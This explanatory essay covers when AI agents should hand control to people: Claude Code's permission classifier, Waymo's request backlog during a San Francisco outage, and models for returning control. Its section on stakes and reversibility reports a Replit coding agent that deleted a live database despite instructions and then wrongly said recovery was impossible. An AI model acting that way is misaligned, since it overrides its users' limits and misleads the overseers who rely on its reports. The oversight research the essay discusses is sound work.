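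An automatic check can reduce how many requests reach a person. In the same experiment, a classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic now uses this classifier by default for many users. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the new default was safe, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

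### The San Francisco power outage

The load can also rise suddenly if many agents meet the same unusual situation at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

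At a city hearing the following March, officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some of these stops may not have come from unanswered requests. Video at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo's cars. The surge also delayed answers on the company's hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

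Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a team can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is almost no wait. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a person. A handoff now involves a much longer wait, although nothing about the individual crossing has changed. A threshold that each car applies separately, with a fixed penalty for handing off, doesn't account for this.

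Waymo's account leaves out the facts needed to tell whether this was an unfamiliar success that triggered needless handoffs. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could handle dark signals, as Waymo had designed them to do. But the company does not say how many crossings followed a confirmation, or how often the person told the car to do something else. Most requests were needless if people almost always approved the car's plan, but if they often corrected it, the requests prevented mistakes and the team was too small.

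Waymo's response suggests that the cars made unnecessary handoffs. The company describes the requests as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages, and says it is giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross more decisively. A single dark signal was not entirely new to the cars, but the number of dark signals at once was unusual, and a novelty score for a single crossing would not measure that. Waymo doesn't say whether a novelty score, low confidence or a fixed rule triggered the requests.

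Novelty triggers seem especially prone to surges like this, because a change in the surroundings can make every agent's input unfamiliar at the same time. An operator can prepare by testing how the whole fleet behaves when many agents request help at once, and by giving each agent something safe to do while it waits. Stopping in place is not always safe, because a car waiting in a junction can block a fire engine.

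### How often agents stop and people step in

Coding agents often stop to ask their users questions. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent, according to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study.

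People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which means fewer approval requests but relies on them to notice problems.

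People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In some of these cases the agent probably should have asked, which would fit the HiL-Bench finding that agents often carry on without facts they need. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The models and the users' skills also changed, so this doesn't show that fewer interventions improved the results. To estimate *r* and *d* for the agent's questions, researchers would have to let the agent ask in some sessions and make it continue without asking in others.

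### Stakes and reversibility

Higher stakes lower the threshold for handing over, meaning the system's probability of error above which a handoff is worthwhile, but never below the human's own error rate. If the human errs on 10 percent of cases and a handoff costs 5, the threshold is 60 percent when a success is worth 10, 15 percent when it is worth 100, and 10.5 percent when it is worth 1,000. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent or less would require a human who makes fewer errors.

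According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, how strict monitoring should be depends on the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Handling financial data has higher stakes than summarising a document. Payments, deletions and sent messages are harder to reverse than work in a test environment. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one with a fixed procedure.

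Reversibility affects two parts of the condition, *V* and *r*. If someone can easily undo a mistake, the loss is little more than the effort of undoing it, so *V* is small and the agent should rarely hand over. An irreversible mistake makes *V* large, and *r* drops to zero once the agent has acted, so the handoff must come before the action. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An alarm after the deletion could only have limited the damage.

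An agent can therefore work alone on the reversible parts of a task and hand over just before an irreversible step. For example, it can draft a message and ask before sending it. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, a person would check 80 of 10,000 actions, far fewer than the monitor's 670 alarms. This rule does not require predicting failure, but it requires a reliable list of irreversible actions and misses reversible mistakes that build up unnoticed. Yan and colleagues regard restricted permissions and separate test environments as the first line of defence, with adaptive supervision for the decisions that remain.

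### When control should return to the agent

A handoff can end as soon as the person answers a question, for example by confirming that a car may cross. If the person took over because the agent was making mistakes, someone has to decide when it is safe to give control back.

Yan and colleagues treat this as a problem of changing risk. In their model, each mistake raises the rate of further mistakes for a while, because a wrong claim may stay in the agent's notes and mislead it later. With one kind of mistake, a simple version of the rate at time *t* is

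*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *α* exp(−*β*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *μ* is the normal rate, *t*ᵢ are the times of earlier mistakes, *α* is the increase after each one, and *β* sets how fast the increase fades.

Suppose an agent normally makes one mistake per 100 minutes, but each mistake raises the rate by four per 100 minutes, and this increase halves every ten minutes. The rate is then 5 right after a mistake, 3 after ten minutes and 2 after twenty. If a person takes over whenever the rate exceeds 4 and returns control once it falls below 4, the agent resumes after about four minutes, at nearly four times its normal rate. The next mistake would trigger another handoff. If control instead returns at a second, lower threshold of 2, the person stays in charge for twenty minutes.

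Frequent switching is wasteful because the person has to understand the state of the work at every handoff. Yan and colleagues therefore penalize each switch in their model. They also let the person choose how much effort to put into checking, and assume that checking makes one mistake less likely to lead to another.

Some evidence from real agents suggests that mistakes cluster. Yan and colleagues fitted their model to coding sessions and tested it on 78 further sessions with 52 mistakes. Including the history of mistakes improved the model's predictions, raising the likelihood it assigned to each mistake that occurred by about 21 percent on average. It also improved predictions of failure in a separate set of 950 runs. Yan and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory, and their labels for the mistakes in the coding sessions are provisional.

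An agent's mistakes may cluster because one causes the next, or because some tasks are harder than others. If a false claim in the agent's notes is misleading it, a person can correct the claim and return control quickly. If the task is beyond the agent, the risk will be just as high when it resumes, so the person should finish the work. Past mistakes can improve predictions of later ones in either case, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

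What a handoff achieves also depends on the signal that triggered it. A novelty score stays high as long as the scene remains unusual, so an agent that waits for it to fall might not get control back until the scene changes. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by storing the mentor's answer, which makes similar inputs familiar. After a handoff for low competence, the agent can re-estimate its competence using the person's correction, provided it doesn't remain overconfident.

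Yan and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to switch control between the human and the agent, and how much to check. It balanced results, risk and cost better than leaving either one in charge throughout. But they tested it only in simulations, where the supervisor saw every mistake as soon as it happened. People often discover real agents' mistakes later, so a supervisor who has seen none for twenty minutes may return control too soon.
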